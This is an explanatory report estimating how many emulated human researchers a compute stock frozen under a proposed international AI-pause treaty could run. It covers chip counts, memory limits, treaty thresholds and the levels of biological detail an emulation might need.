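# How many emulated researchers a capped compute stock could run, and whether their work would be decisive

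## The plan to use emulated researchers during an AI pause

Whole brain emulation is proposed software that would reproduce the working of a particular brain closely enough to think and act as its owner would. Nobody has built an emulation of a human or even a mouse. The idea comes up in discussions of a pause on frontier AI, meaning an international agreement to stop training more capable systems until someone knows how to make them safe. A pause would only provide time, and somebody would still have to do the work that would let it end. Some people would give that work to emulations by copying a few trusted researchers into software, running many copies at high speed, and having them work on policy or on AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that do what people want). A copy running at five times human speed would live through a year in about ten weeks, so a hundred copies would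 live through a combined hundred years in that time.

The hope that these copies would keep human values rests on a distinction between emulation and simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as a model that matches a system's outputs by any means, and an emulation as one that matches them by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. The report reserves "whole" for models with at least 90% of a brain's neurons, and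 warns that a model can meet the minimum standard for an emulation and still be a poor likeness of the original brain.

### The argument and its four premises

David Dalrymple, a researcher who goes by davidad, presented one detailed version of the plan at a workshop in Oxfordshire in May 2023. In the report of that meeting, Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the organisers describe emulation as a route to software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". Their conditions are that AGI (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) does not come too soon, that a concerted effort can speed emulation up, and that this effort does not create new dangers.

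*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a dialogue between Dalrymple, Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and the LessWrong user jacobjacob, makes the strategic case most plainly. ("Uploading" is the popular word for emulating a particular person.) jacobjacob presented uploading as a third route to a good outcome, besides slowing progress in AI or speeding up progress in alignment, because it would run the alignment researchers faster while leaving them otherwise unchanged. OpenAI's Superalignment project similarly aimed to build an automated alignment scientist, but jacobjacob thought an upload of a human might plausibly carry a better guarantee of alignment than a language model.

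Dalrymple's talk started from AI timelines of ten years. A sceptical memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), links emulation to a pause more clearly. The LessWrong user djbinder, who wrote it with help from the AI model Claude, argues that emulation will almost certainly arrive after AGI, when AI systems could do nearly any intellectual task better and more cheaply. djbinder therefore thinks the best case for emulation is a world that has recognised the danger and agreed a global moratorium, which would leave time to build and use emulations.

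The plan depends on four assumptions: someone can build an emulation of a particular person, its operators can copy it, they can run it faster than a living brain, and thinking is enough to do the work that would end the pause safely.

Dalrymple argues from the speed of thought that building a brain emulation may be possible. People react quickly, so single neurons must respond more quickly still. In that time, chemicals can drift no further than the tiny gap between one neuron and the next. Whatever else carries thought must then be electrical, and since voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes, the processing must happen in cell membranes and at the junctions between cells. If so, a scan can ignore most of the brain's chemistry, but not the many kinds of protein that sit in those membranes and set how each neuron responds. Dalrymple put the chance that these proteins would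 be a blocker at about 70%.

A commenter on the dialogue pointed out that most of what people care about in a mind takes minutes or longer, not three seconds. The brain may be changing its own connections over those longer spans, and the argument from reaction times does not cover such changes. The participants listed a related question as unanswered, whether an upload might resemble H.M., the patient who could not form new memories. An emulated researcher who could not retain what it learned would be of little use in a pause. Errors in how the emulation learns could also undermine the claim about values. If the learning rules are slightly wrong, djbinder expects something like the effect of chronic drug use, with the person still recognisable but their learning, emotional regulation and personality altered. Thiergart granted that the argument for alignment is only as strong as the emulation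 is faithful.

The easiest premise to grant is that emulations can be copied, since once the scan and the model exist as data, another copy needs only another set of chips. Speeding them up is harder than it sounds, because the thousands of chips that share one brain must all finish each small step of simulated time before any of them can start the next. djbinder estimates a ceiling of about five times human speed. Some work, such as proving a theorem or drafting a treaty, takes little besides thought, but testing an idea on a real AI model takes chips, which a pause may restrict and which the emulations are themselves using. There is a separate dispute over whether a large supply of thinking would change how a pause ends.

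### How far off emulation is in 2026

An emulation requires a wiring diagram of the brain (a connectome), recordings of the brain's activity, and a model that turns the two into a running simulation. Work on all three has gone furthest in very small animals.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Its connectome took 16 years to map and was published in 1986, according to Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds*. Forty years later, the most advanced model of the worm, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic movement, but its connections are fixed, so it cannot learn. It also does not represent any individual worm, as djbinder notes.

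Wiring maps are further along for fruit flies. In September 2026 an international team published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, with 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections. Seven electron microscopes ran for a year to produce the images, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Six months earlier, the startup Eon Systems had made a much bolder claim in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, where its chief executive, Andregg (2026), reported "91% behavior accuracy" from a fly model. The model combined an earlier fly connectome with a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit others, and a very simple rule for when a neuron fires.

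Eon's announcement does not show that it emulated a fly. The brain model in its demonstration chose among a few commands, such as "go forward" or "groom", and passed them to a separate body model that already knew how to walk and groom. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) points out that a simple script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed) could have replaced the connectome and the video would have looked much the same. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that, with a body model like that, even a random generator's output can pass for fly behaviour. The foundation, which works on emulation, would test whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's.

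Larger brains, including the mouse's, lack even a complete wiring diagram. The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons. The largest human piece is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, people had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, the US BRAIN CONNECTS programme aims to produce a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain, but only a lower-resolution one of the human brain. Recording neural activity is further behind than mapping wiring, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution.

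Scanning a whole human brain would destroy it and require an industrial-scale project. In the dialogue, Dalrymple roughly estimated that the scan would take 600,000 microscopes running for ten years, with instruments costing $120 billion, or about $3 billion if X-ray beamlines could work instead. djbinder estimates 16,000 microscopes running for one year, with components costing $1–2 billion, assuming faster optics than anyone has yet combined with the necessary tissue preparation. Neither estimate covers the larger unknown of how to turn a scan into a working model.

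In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, estimated that human emulation was "likely a few decades away" and that fly and zebrafish emulations were three to eight years away. Advanced AI could shorten that a great deal. djbinder thinks that even with superintelligent help, the physical steps would take six months, very optimistically, and more realistically over a year. But a pause is meant to prevent that sort of AI, so an emulation programme during one could use only the AI that the agreement still allowed.

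The estimate below sets all this aside and assumes a working emulation of a human researcher, with memory and values intact. It covers how much compute the emulation would need and how much work it would do.

### Neurons, chips and speed

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other neurons and, when their combined signal is strong enough, fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels to synapses, junctions where it makes other neurons more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and the brain learns in large part by changing these strengths. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, by djbinder's estimate, 170 trillion synapses. That is about two thousand synapses per neuron, so most of the data in an emulation describes synapses.

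A computer running an emulation stores numbers for all of these and updates them in steps of perhaps a tenth of a millisecond. Engineers count the arithmetic this takes in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is how many of these operations a machine does each second. The emulation's numbers also have to be kept right beside the processor, in fast memory called high-bandwidth memory, because fetching them from ordinary storage at every step would be far too slow.

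Computing capacity is usually measured against Nvidia's H100, an AI chip with 80 gigabytes of fast memory. It does 67 trillion FLOP/s in the kind of arithmetic that djbinder considers usable for simulating brains. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one such chip, on any hardware. Two machines with the same number of H100-equivalents do arithmetic equally fast but can have very different amounts of memory.

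The real-time factor measures an emulation's speed as simulated time divided by clock time. At a factor of 1, the emulation runs at human speed. At 5, it experiences five days per clock day, and at 0.01, it takes a hundred clock days to experience one day. An emulation-year is one year of experience for one emulation, however long that takes on the clock.

### The formula

These quantities combine into one line:

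Emulation-years per year = (stock × share allotted × fraction of time in use ÷ chips per emulation) × real-time factor

The part in brackets is the average number of emulations running at any moment. Suppose a pause leaves ten million H100-equivalents in the world, governments allocate a tenth of them to emulation, and those chips run 80% of the time. On average, 800,000 chips would be running, enough for 40 emulations at djbinder's central figure of 20,000 chips each. Together, the emulations would live 40 emulation-years per calendar year at human speed, or 200 at five times human speed.

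| Term | Toy value | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of chips | 10 million | "How much compute a capped regime leaves" |
| Share allotted; fraction of time in use | 10%; 80% | Assumptions, which enter in "Emulation-years supplied at each level of detail" |
| Chips per emulation | 20,000 | "How much detail an emulated researcher needs, and what each level costs", then "From operations per second to a number of chips"; "Checking the estimate against real brain-scale simulations" tests the result |
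| Real-time factor | 1 or 5 | "Running copies faster or running more of them" |

The toy values for chips and speed are both shaky. Twenty thousand H100s hold 1.6 petabytes of fast memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), but djbinder estimates that the synapse data would take 3 to 5 petabytes. Without compression, that would fill roughly 38,000 to 63,000 chips. If each emulation needs 40,000 chips and runs with no speed-up, the same stock yields 20 emulation-years a year instead of 200.

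No one can set the number of emulations and their real-time factor independently. If an emulation needs its chips mainly to hold the synapses in memory, those chips have spare arithmetic capacity, and the emulation can run somewhat faster without more chips. Once that capacity is used up, a higher real-time factor requires more chips for each emulation, which leaves room for fewer emulations.

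## How much compute a capped regime leaves

The compute available for emulation depends on what a pause restricts, because a limit on training AI does not by itself remove any chips. The main case here is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would keep AI below dangerous levels for as long as necessary, possibly decades.

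### What the draft treaty restricts

The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. MIRI's *Summary* adds a ban on post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP. These limits are low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the ceiling.

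These thresholds count all the arithmetic in a run, however long it takes, so even a small machine could eventually reach them. The draft therefore also limits unmonitored machines. Anyone with a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored facility. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives an H100's rated speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision number format that AI models tolerate well. At that speed, sixteen H100s would pass 10^22 FLOP in about four days and 10^24 in a year. Real training runs fall well short of the rated speed, so they would take longer.

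Scher and colleagues would keep the chips under inspection rather than decommission them, so that people could go on using existing AI models. They acknowledge that if the chips were decommissioned, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to stop it.

The draft does not freeze production either. Under MIRI's outline, chip factories would have to accept monitoring or close, and the treaty's technical body would have to approve sales of advanced chips. Research on faster or more efficient AI chips could be restricted or banned. The stock could therefore keep growing, though perhaps with chips not much better than today's. The estimates below make the stricter assumption that the stock is frozen, because governments that feared a sudden rush to build superintelligence would have good reason to stop adding chips.

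The rules on what the remaining chips may run matter as much as the number of chips. The draft allows existing models to stay in use and exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and scientific discovery. A brain emulation fits none of these categories neatly, because it is not a copy of an existing AI model and would keep changing its synapses as it learned. If inspectors counted that learning as training, an emulation running on 20,000 H100s, at 67 trillion FLOP/s per chip, would exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in less than nine days. An emulation programme would almost certainly need its own exemption. The draft leaves some room for one, since the technical body could authorise specialised training runs for narrow safety or medical purposes.

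Two of the verification rules could also hinder emulation. A facility would have to shut if inspectors could not confirm what its chips were doing. The technical body could also limit the speed of the links between chips to prevent large training runs, which depend on fast links. Emulations need fast links too, to keep the chips running one brain synchronized, so the limit could make emulation very slow or impossible.

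### How many chips there are

The best public counts come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave its first published total, more than 15 million H100-equivalents. By May 2026 the total had risen to about 20 million sold by the end of 2025, three times as many as by the end of 2024, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of those were running if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six.

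Multiplying two further estimates gives about 33 million H100-equivalents for mid-2026. The sales records behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* add up to 12.6 million by mid-2025, and capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 over the following year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

That number is uncertain. For most individual chips, Epoch AI gives a range from about two-thirds to one and a half times its central estimate. The count leaves out smaller manufacturers, includes chips still awaiting installation, and does not subtract retired chips. Retirements matter little while the stock is growing this fast, but they would matter a great deal in a freeze.

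The date of a freeze matters more than any of these errors. At 2.6 times a year, the stock grows by about 8% a month, so a freeze at the end of 2026 would leave roughly 53 million H100-equivalents instead of 33 million. Growth has slowed since the 2023 surge, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that quarterly additions have still grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

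Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. No single data centre holds much of it. The largest in late May 2026 was Meta's Prometheus, with 760,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July, about 3% of the mid-2026 stock.

### Why the H100-equivalent misleads

To count a chip in H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. The draft treaty uses 16-bit arithmetic instead. Epoch AI points out that most chips do about half as many operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit. Their speed relative to an H100 therefore hardly changes, and a stock of 33 million H100-equivalents under one definition is about 33 million under the other.

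Converting the count back into speed can overstate the compute available for brain simulation. AI chips get most of their rated performance from circuits that multiply large grids of numbers, but a brain simulation spends much of its time on other work, such as updating each neuron's voltage and delivering spikes to scattered memory addresses. That work needs general arithmetic, which the H100 performs at 67 trillion operations per second, about a thirtieth of its 8-bit rating.

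Newer chips widen the gap. Nvidia's B300 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents because it is much faster at 8-bit work, but by Nvidia's specifications it does only about 75 trillion general operations per second, barely more than the H100. Google's and Amazon's AI chips are built around grid multiplication and can do little general arithmetic. Rating each Nvidia and AMD chip in Epoch AI's records at its own general speed gives about 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s for everything sold by late 2025. That is a little over half of what the total would be if every H100-equivalent were an actual H100.

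Memory varies even more from chip to chip. The counts below come from Epoch AI's sales records and the memory sizes from the manufacturers.

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Fast memory per chip | Memory per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 288 GB | 114 GB |
| Nvidia H20 (made for export to China) | 0.15 | 96 GB | 640 GB |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | 32 GB | 34 GB |

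The H20 is a poor chip by the usual measure because Nvidia slowed its arithmetic to comply with US export rules, but it is better than an H100 for holding a brain's synapses. A warehouse of TPU v6e chips would have about a twentieth of the memory of a warehouse of H20s with the same official capacity.

Adding up the memory of every chip in those records gives about 2 exabytes by late 2025 (an exabyte is a thousand petabytes), or roughly 110 gigabytes per H100-equivalent. A separate estimate based on memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their fast memory, supports this. Epoch AI calculated that all AI chips shipped have a total bandwidth of 68 to 75 million terabytes per second. The main chips on the market can read their entire memory 28 to 42 times a second, and dividing the total bandwidth by those rates gives 1.6 to 2.7 exabytes.

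The ratio of memory to arithmetic has probably not changed much since. If we assume a slightly cautious 100 gigabytes per H100-equivalent, the mid-2026 stock has about 3.3 exabytes of memory.

Memory requirements also limit where emulations could run. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total. Djbinder's figure for one brain is 3 to 5 petabytes, at least two thousand times as much. Someone could exploit the treaty's definition by buying H20s, because 107 of them count as only 16 H100-equivalents, but they would still have only about 10 terabytes. Every human emulation would therefore have to run in a monitored facility. Its operators could not start in secret and ask permission later, and the United States and China, which would share control of the treaty's technical body, could each refuse permission.

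### Three stocks

The rest of the estimate uses three stock sizes. The largest is 30 million H100-equivalents, which is the world's supply of AI chips at mid-2026, rounded down from 33 million to allow for failed or retired chips. The other two are 3 million and 300,000.

| Stock | H100-equivalents | General arithmetic | Fast memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world, frozen | 30 million | 10^21 FLOP/s | 3 exabytes |
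| 10% | 3 million | 10^20 FLOP/s | 300 petabytes |
| 1% | 300,000 | 10^19 FLOP/s | 30 petabytes |

The arithmetic column extends the late-2025 sum to mid-2026 and is the roughest of the three. The whole stock is equivalent to only about 15 million real H100s if arithmetic is what limits emulation, or about 37 million if memory is. These percentages already include the share allotted to emulation, so that term in the formula should be 100% when the smaller stocks are used.

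The whole stock sets an upper bound, because if it could not support enough emulations to matter, no smaller share could. Nobody would devote all of it to emulation, since that would mean switching off every chatbot, recommendation feed and AI coding tool on Earth, and the draft treaty aims to keep existing AI in use.

Ten per cent is about as much as China has received since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used a similar share at the end of 2025, 10% to 15% of the world's running compute, for all its research, training and products. A ban on large training runs would release some chips, but a project on this scale would still compete for compute with the daily AI use of hundreds of millions of people. To secure that much, governments would have to treat emulation as one of the main purposes of the pause.

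One per cent is much easier to imagine. It is about the size of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Anthropic agreed to rent in 2026. At $43,000 per B300, the price in Epoch AI's records, the chips would cost about $5 billion, excluding buildings and power. That is a large sum for a research programme, but governments have paid more for single scientific projects.

### How fast a frozen stock wears out

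A frozen stock shrinks if nobody replaces broken chips, but how quickly is uncertain. Epoch AI says only that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that the exact figure is controversial. In the simplest model, a fixed fraction *f* of the surviving chips fails each year, so the share left after *t* years is (1 − *f*)^*t*.

| Annual loss | Left after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Total use before the stock is gone |
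|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 19.5 years of the full stock |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 9.5 years |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% | 4.5 years |

The loss rates are assumptions chosen to span a plausible range. The last column gives the total computing the stock would ever do. At a loss rate of 10% a year, that total equals nine and a half years of computing with every chip working, even if the pause never ended. A longer pause gives researchers more time to think, but past the first decade or so it adds little to what emulations could contribute on the original hardware.

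Chips may also wear out with age instead of failing at random, in which case a young stock would keep most of its capacity for several years and then lose it quickly. The stock is young because it has grown so fast. On the figures above, about 62% of the chips in existence at mid-2026 were less than a year old and 89% were less than two. If every chip lasted exactly six years, a stock frozen then would have 89% of its capacity after four years, 62% after five and none after six. Real lifetimes vary, so the drop would be less sudden, but a programme that took several years to build its first working emulation could still find the hardware failing just when it was needed.

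Operators could delay this by running chips more gently or keeping some switched off as spares. Replacing failed chips would work better, and the draft treaty would allow it if the factories accepted monitoring. If 10% of the whole stock failed each year, operators would need to replace 3 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it could replace a year's losses in less than five months. For emulation, though, the replacements would have to match the lost chips in memory and general arithmetic, which a treaty that counted only H100-equivalents would not ensure.

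## How much detail an emulated researcher needs, and what each level costs

A model of the brain can represent each neuron with a single number or track every molecule inside it. This choice affects how much compute an emulation needs, and it matters far more than uncertainty about the number of chips. Zanichelli and colleagues quote a 2008 roadmap's range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s for one human brain. All the AI chips in the world at mid-2026 supply about 10^21 FLOP/s.

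An emulation can leave out fine detail only if the brain has what *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) calls scale separation, meaning that small-scale events affect the larger scale only through a few summary quantities. A model that keeps those quantities can ignore the rest. Computers have this property, so an engineer can reproduce what a program does from the bits, without modelling the electric currents that carry them. Turbulent fluids lack it, because tiny eddies change the large ones. Nobody knows the scale below which the brain's detail can be ignored, and the paper accepts that if no such scale exists, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

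### The roadmap's levels of detail

The roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, where John Fiala proposed a series of levels of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it into eleven levels. The two coarsest describe modules or brain regions and leave out neurons. The finest is a quantum simulation, which may be impossible even in principle. The table lists the eight in between, with the roadmap's estimates for a human brain running at human speed, rounded to powers of ten. Each level includes the detail in the coarser ones and adds more.

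| Level | What it adds | FLOP/s | Storage (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons, and the connections between groups | 10^15 | 10^14 |
| Spiking network | The firing of each neuron and the changing state of each synapse | 10^18 | 10^16 |
| Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages within each neuron | 10^22 | 10^16 |
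| Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the small molecules in cell chemistry | 10^25 | 10^18 |
| Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and how active each gene is | 10^26 | 10^19 |
| States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together into larger machines | 10^27 | 10^20 |
| Distribution of complexes | Where those machines sit inside the cell | 10^30 | 10^21 |
| Single molecules | The position and chance behaviour of each molecule | 10^43 | 10^26 |

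Emulating a brain in finer detail takes more computing but less understanding of how the brain works. Physicists understand how molecules move, whereas nobody can write down what a brain region computes. A modeller with unlimited hardware would therefore simulate the chemistry and let thought emerge from it, but the hardware a pause might leave would be far too little for that. At the metabolome level, all the world's AI chips together would run one brain at a ten-thousandth of human speed.

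The roadmap's forecasts of hardware prices were too optimistic. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, it predicted that $1 million would buy a supercomputer fast enough for a spiking network by 2019 and for electrophysiology by 2033. Supercomputers passed 10^18 FLOP/s in the 2020s, but such a machine typically costs $600 million, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

In an informal poll, most people at the workshop thought emulation would need a level of detail between the spiking network and the metabolome. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might have to include the states or positions of protein complexes, even if later ones could work with much less detail. Fiala considered a spiking network the minimum for capturing an individual brain, and thought the metabolome or something finer was probably necessary to capture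 everything that ion channels, chemical messengers and proteins contribute to thinking.

That was a small group almost twenty years ago, and no experiment since has settled the question. The point about first emulations is bad news for a pause, because any emulations built during one would be the first, and their makers would not yet know which details they could safely drop.

### Counting the operations

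Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the compute an emulation needs by multiplying the number of arithmetic operations needed to update one neuron or synapse for one time step, the number of steps in a simulated second, and the number of neurons or synapses in the brain. With steps of a tenth of a millisecond, there are 10,000 updates per simulated second. They do this for two models, here called the simple case and the detailed case.

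The simple case uses integrate-and-fire neurons. Each neuron has a voltage V, which leaks towards a resting value and rises with the incoming current I. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V drops back. One update is

V_new = V + (Δt ÷ τ) × (V_rest − V + R × I)

where Δt is the time step, τ sets how fast the voltage leaks away, and R is the electrical resistance of the cell's membrane. This takes only a handful of operations. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond, which for 86 billion neurons comes to at most 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

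Synapses need far more compute than neurons because there are two thousand times as many of them. In the simple case, a spike sets off a current that rises and then decays along a fixed curve called the alpha function. A program can compute this curve by tracking two numbers per synapse, using about four operations per step. For 170 trillion synapses, that comes to 6.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

That rough count is close to the published figure. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* gives about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory for a human brain with the simplest possible neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), gives the same rounded figures for human-scale simulation in general.

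The detailed case divides each neuron into five compartments, such as the cell body and stretches of its branches, each with its own voltage. The voltage follows the equation that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, after experiments on the giant nerve fibre of the squid:

C × dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge. The three subtracted terms are the currents of sodium, potassium, and everything else that leaks through. Each g is the conductance when that current's channels are fully open, and each E is the voltage at which the current stops. m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and measure how far the channels have opened. They also change with the voltage, so a simulation must solve four linked equations for every compartment at every time step.

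Synapses in the detailed case follow a model by Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram, which gives each synapse a limited store of transmitter. A spike releases a fraction u of the store x and produces a current proportional to u × x. The spike also raises u. Afterwards, the store refills and u falls back. Recent activity can therefore leave a synapse weaker or stronger than usual for up to a few seconds. Updating u, x and the current takes about eight operations per synapse per step, or 80,000 a second.

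In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder multiplies out the detailed case from the tables behind the 2025 report:

| | FLOP/s for one | Number in the brain | Total FLOP/s | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 8 × 10^4 | 1.7 × 10^14 | 1.36 × 10^19 | 98% |
| Neurons | 3.45 × 10^6 | 8.6 × 10^10 | 0.03 × 10^19 | 2% |
| Whole brain | | | 1.39 × 10^19 | |

Simplifying the neurons therefore saves almost no compute, though making them much more elaborate would add a noticeable amount. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that highly detailed models might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. If the compute per compartment stayed the same, 500 compartments per neuron would bring the neurons to 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about twice as much as the synapses. The roadmap's figure for electrophysiology is several hundred times higher still, largely because it divides neurons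 even more finely.

Both cases also assume that the program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, although most neurons fire only a few times a second. Updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it would avoid most of this arithmetic and greatly reduce the number of chips needed.

Memory use is harder to reduce. In the detailed case, each synapse needs three changing numbers and the address of the neuron it connects to. These four values take four bytes each, so a synapse needs 16 bytes and the whole brain needs 2.7 petabytes. Even a model whose synapses never changed would need the addresses. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so a plain list of the brain's connections would fill about 0.8 petabytes.

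An emulated person would also need at least a simulated body and surroundings, because people cut off from sensation begin to think and perceive less well within days. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate several hundred trillion FLOP/s for an environment that convinces all the senses and about a hundred trillion for the body. Together that is less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed for the brain.

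### Learning, which both cases leave out

Neither case includes long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses that store what a brain learns. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that such an emulation could not form new memories. It would start with what its original knew when scanned, and it could follow a conversation only as long as the ongoing activity in its circuits retained what had been said. djbinder expects plausible behaviour to last for seconds or minutes.

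An emulation like that might still be of some use. Its operators could start a fresh copy for each short task, such as checking one step of a proof, and keep the results in files. But no copy could do a month of research, because it could not build in the afternoon on what it had worked out that morning.

The brain learns at several speeds. Existing synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes to hours, while neurons grow new connections and drop old ones over days or weeks. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a common model of the faster process, a synapse strengthens if its spike arrives within a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens if it arrives just after.

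Rules like this add little arithmetic. djbinder allows 100 operations each time a spike reaches a synapse, which happens about once a second on average. The total is 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, roughly a thousandth of the whole requirement. Rules that depend on the calcium level in each synapse need more, because calcium changes continuously. To cover these too, djbinder roughly doubles both requirements, to 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s and about 5 petabytes. This estimate, which adds learning to the detailed case and assumes no savings from better software, is the most reasonable central case for an emulated researcher.

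The harder problem is that nobody knows which rules to use. The standard rules reproduce what happens when experimenters stimulate neurons in set patterns, but they may not hold for the brain's natural activity. To find out, researchers would need to watch the same synapses in a living brain for days, but the imaging methods sharp enough to map synapses throughout a brain destroy the tissue.

There is also good evidence that learning depends on chemistry that these rules ignore, since their only input is the timing of spikes. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation. Lack of sleep disrupts memory storage, partly by interfering with protein production. A single amino acid change in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think.

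If an emulation had to simulate all that chemistry as it ran, it would need 10^26 FLOP/s, the proteome level. A 2025 simulation cited by djbinder shows how much computing molecular detail can require. It followed about 1,000 molecules of one signalling pathway in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron that typically carries one synapse. Simulating ten seconds of biological time took about 2,400 hours on a processor core.

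The way to avoid this would be to use such simulations, or experiments on neurons grown in dishes, to work out a compact learning rule in advance, and then run only that rule. This would work if the brain has scale separation for the slow chemistry of learning as well as for the fast signals of thought.

### Whether simple models are enough

Population models are the easiest to rule out. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) reviews how researchers derive them from networks of spiking neurons, which requires, among other things, that the neurons within each group be alike. The resulting models can imitate the slow waves of deep sleep or the effects of an anaesthetic, and Bossard and colleagues argue that the right amount of detail depends on what a model has to explain. A mathematician's knowledge of number theory presumably lies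 in the differences between individual neurons' connections, and averaging removes those differences.

The case that spiking networks are detailed enough is stronger. In 2024 a group at Berkeley built a model of a fruit fly's brain with about 140,000 simple neurons and the brain's exact wiring. When the researchers fed a sugar signal into the taste neurons, activity spread through the model much as it does in real flies, according to Schons.

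Simple model neurons can also learn. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (Collins, 2018) describes an integrate-and-fire model of the honeybee's smell pathway that used spike-timing-dependent plasticity to learn to tell odours apart, in a way consistent with bees' behaviour. Another model of the part of a desert ant's brain that stores memories learned a route from a series of images and could then choose the right directions along it.

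These results are encouraging, but each covers one narrow ability. Most of the virtual fly's brain was inactive during the feeding test, and the model could not fly, court or learn. So a model can pass such a test and still be wrong about nearly everything else the brain does.

Collins argues that a faithful insect emulation will need realistic dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. An integrate-and-fire neuron adds up its inputs regardless of where they arrive. Real dendrites can produce small spikes when several inputs arrive close together, so one neuron may perform computations that would otherwise take a small network.

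Capturing this may take only a few compartments rather than hundreds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five are thought to be enough in many situations. Collins describes a study in which Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues replaced the dendrites of a very detailed model neuron with a few simple units fitted to its behaviour. The simplified neuron's activity was highly similar to the original's. The detailed case's assumption of five compartments therefore seems reasonable.

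There is also a general argument for leaving detail out. Living neurons are noisy, yet people think coherently, so errors smaller than the noise should not matter. Sandberg and Bostrom propose this as a standard for emulations. But they also point out that stimulating a single neuron can sometimes influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so small disturbances do not always fade.

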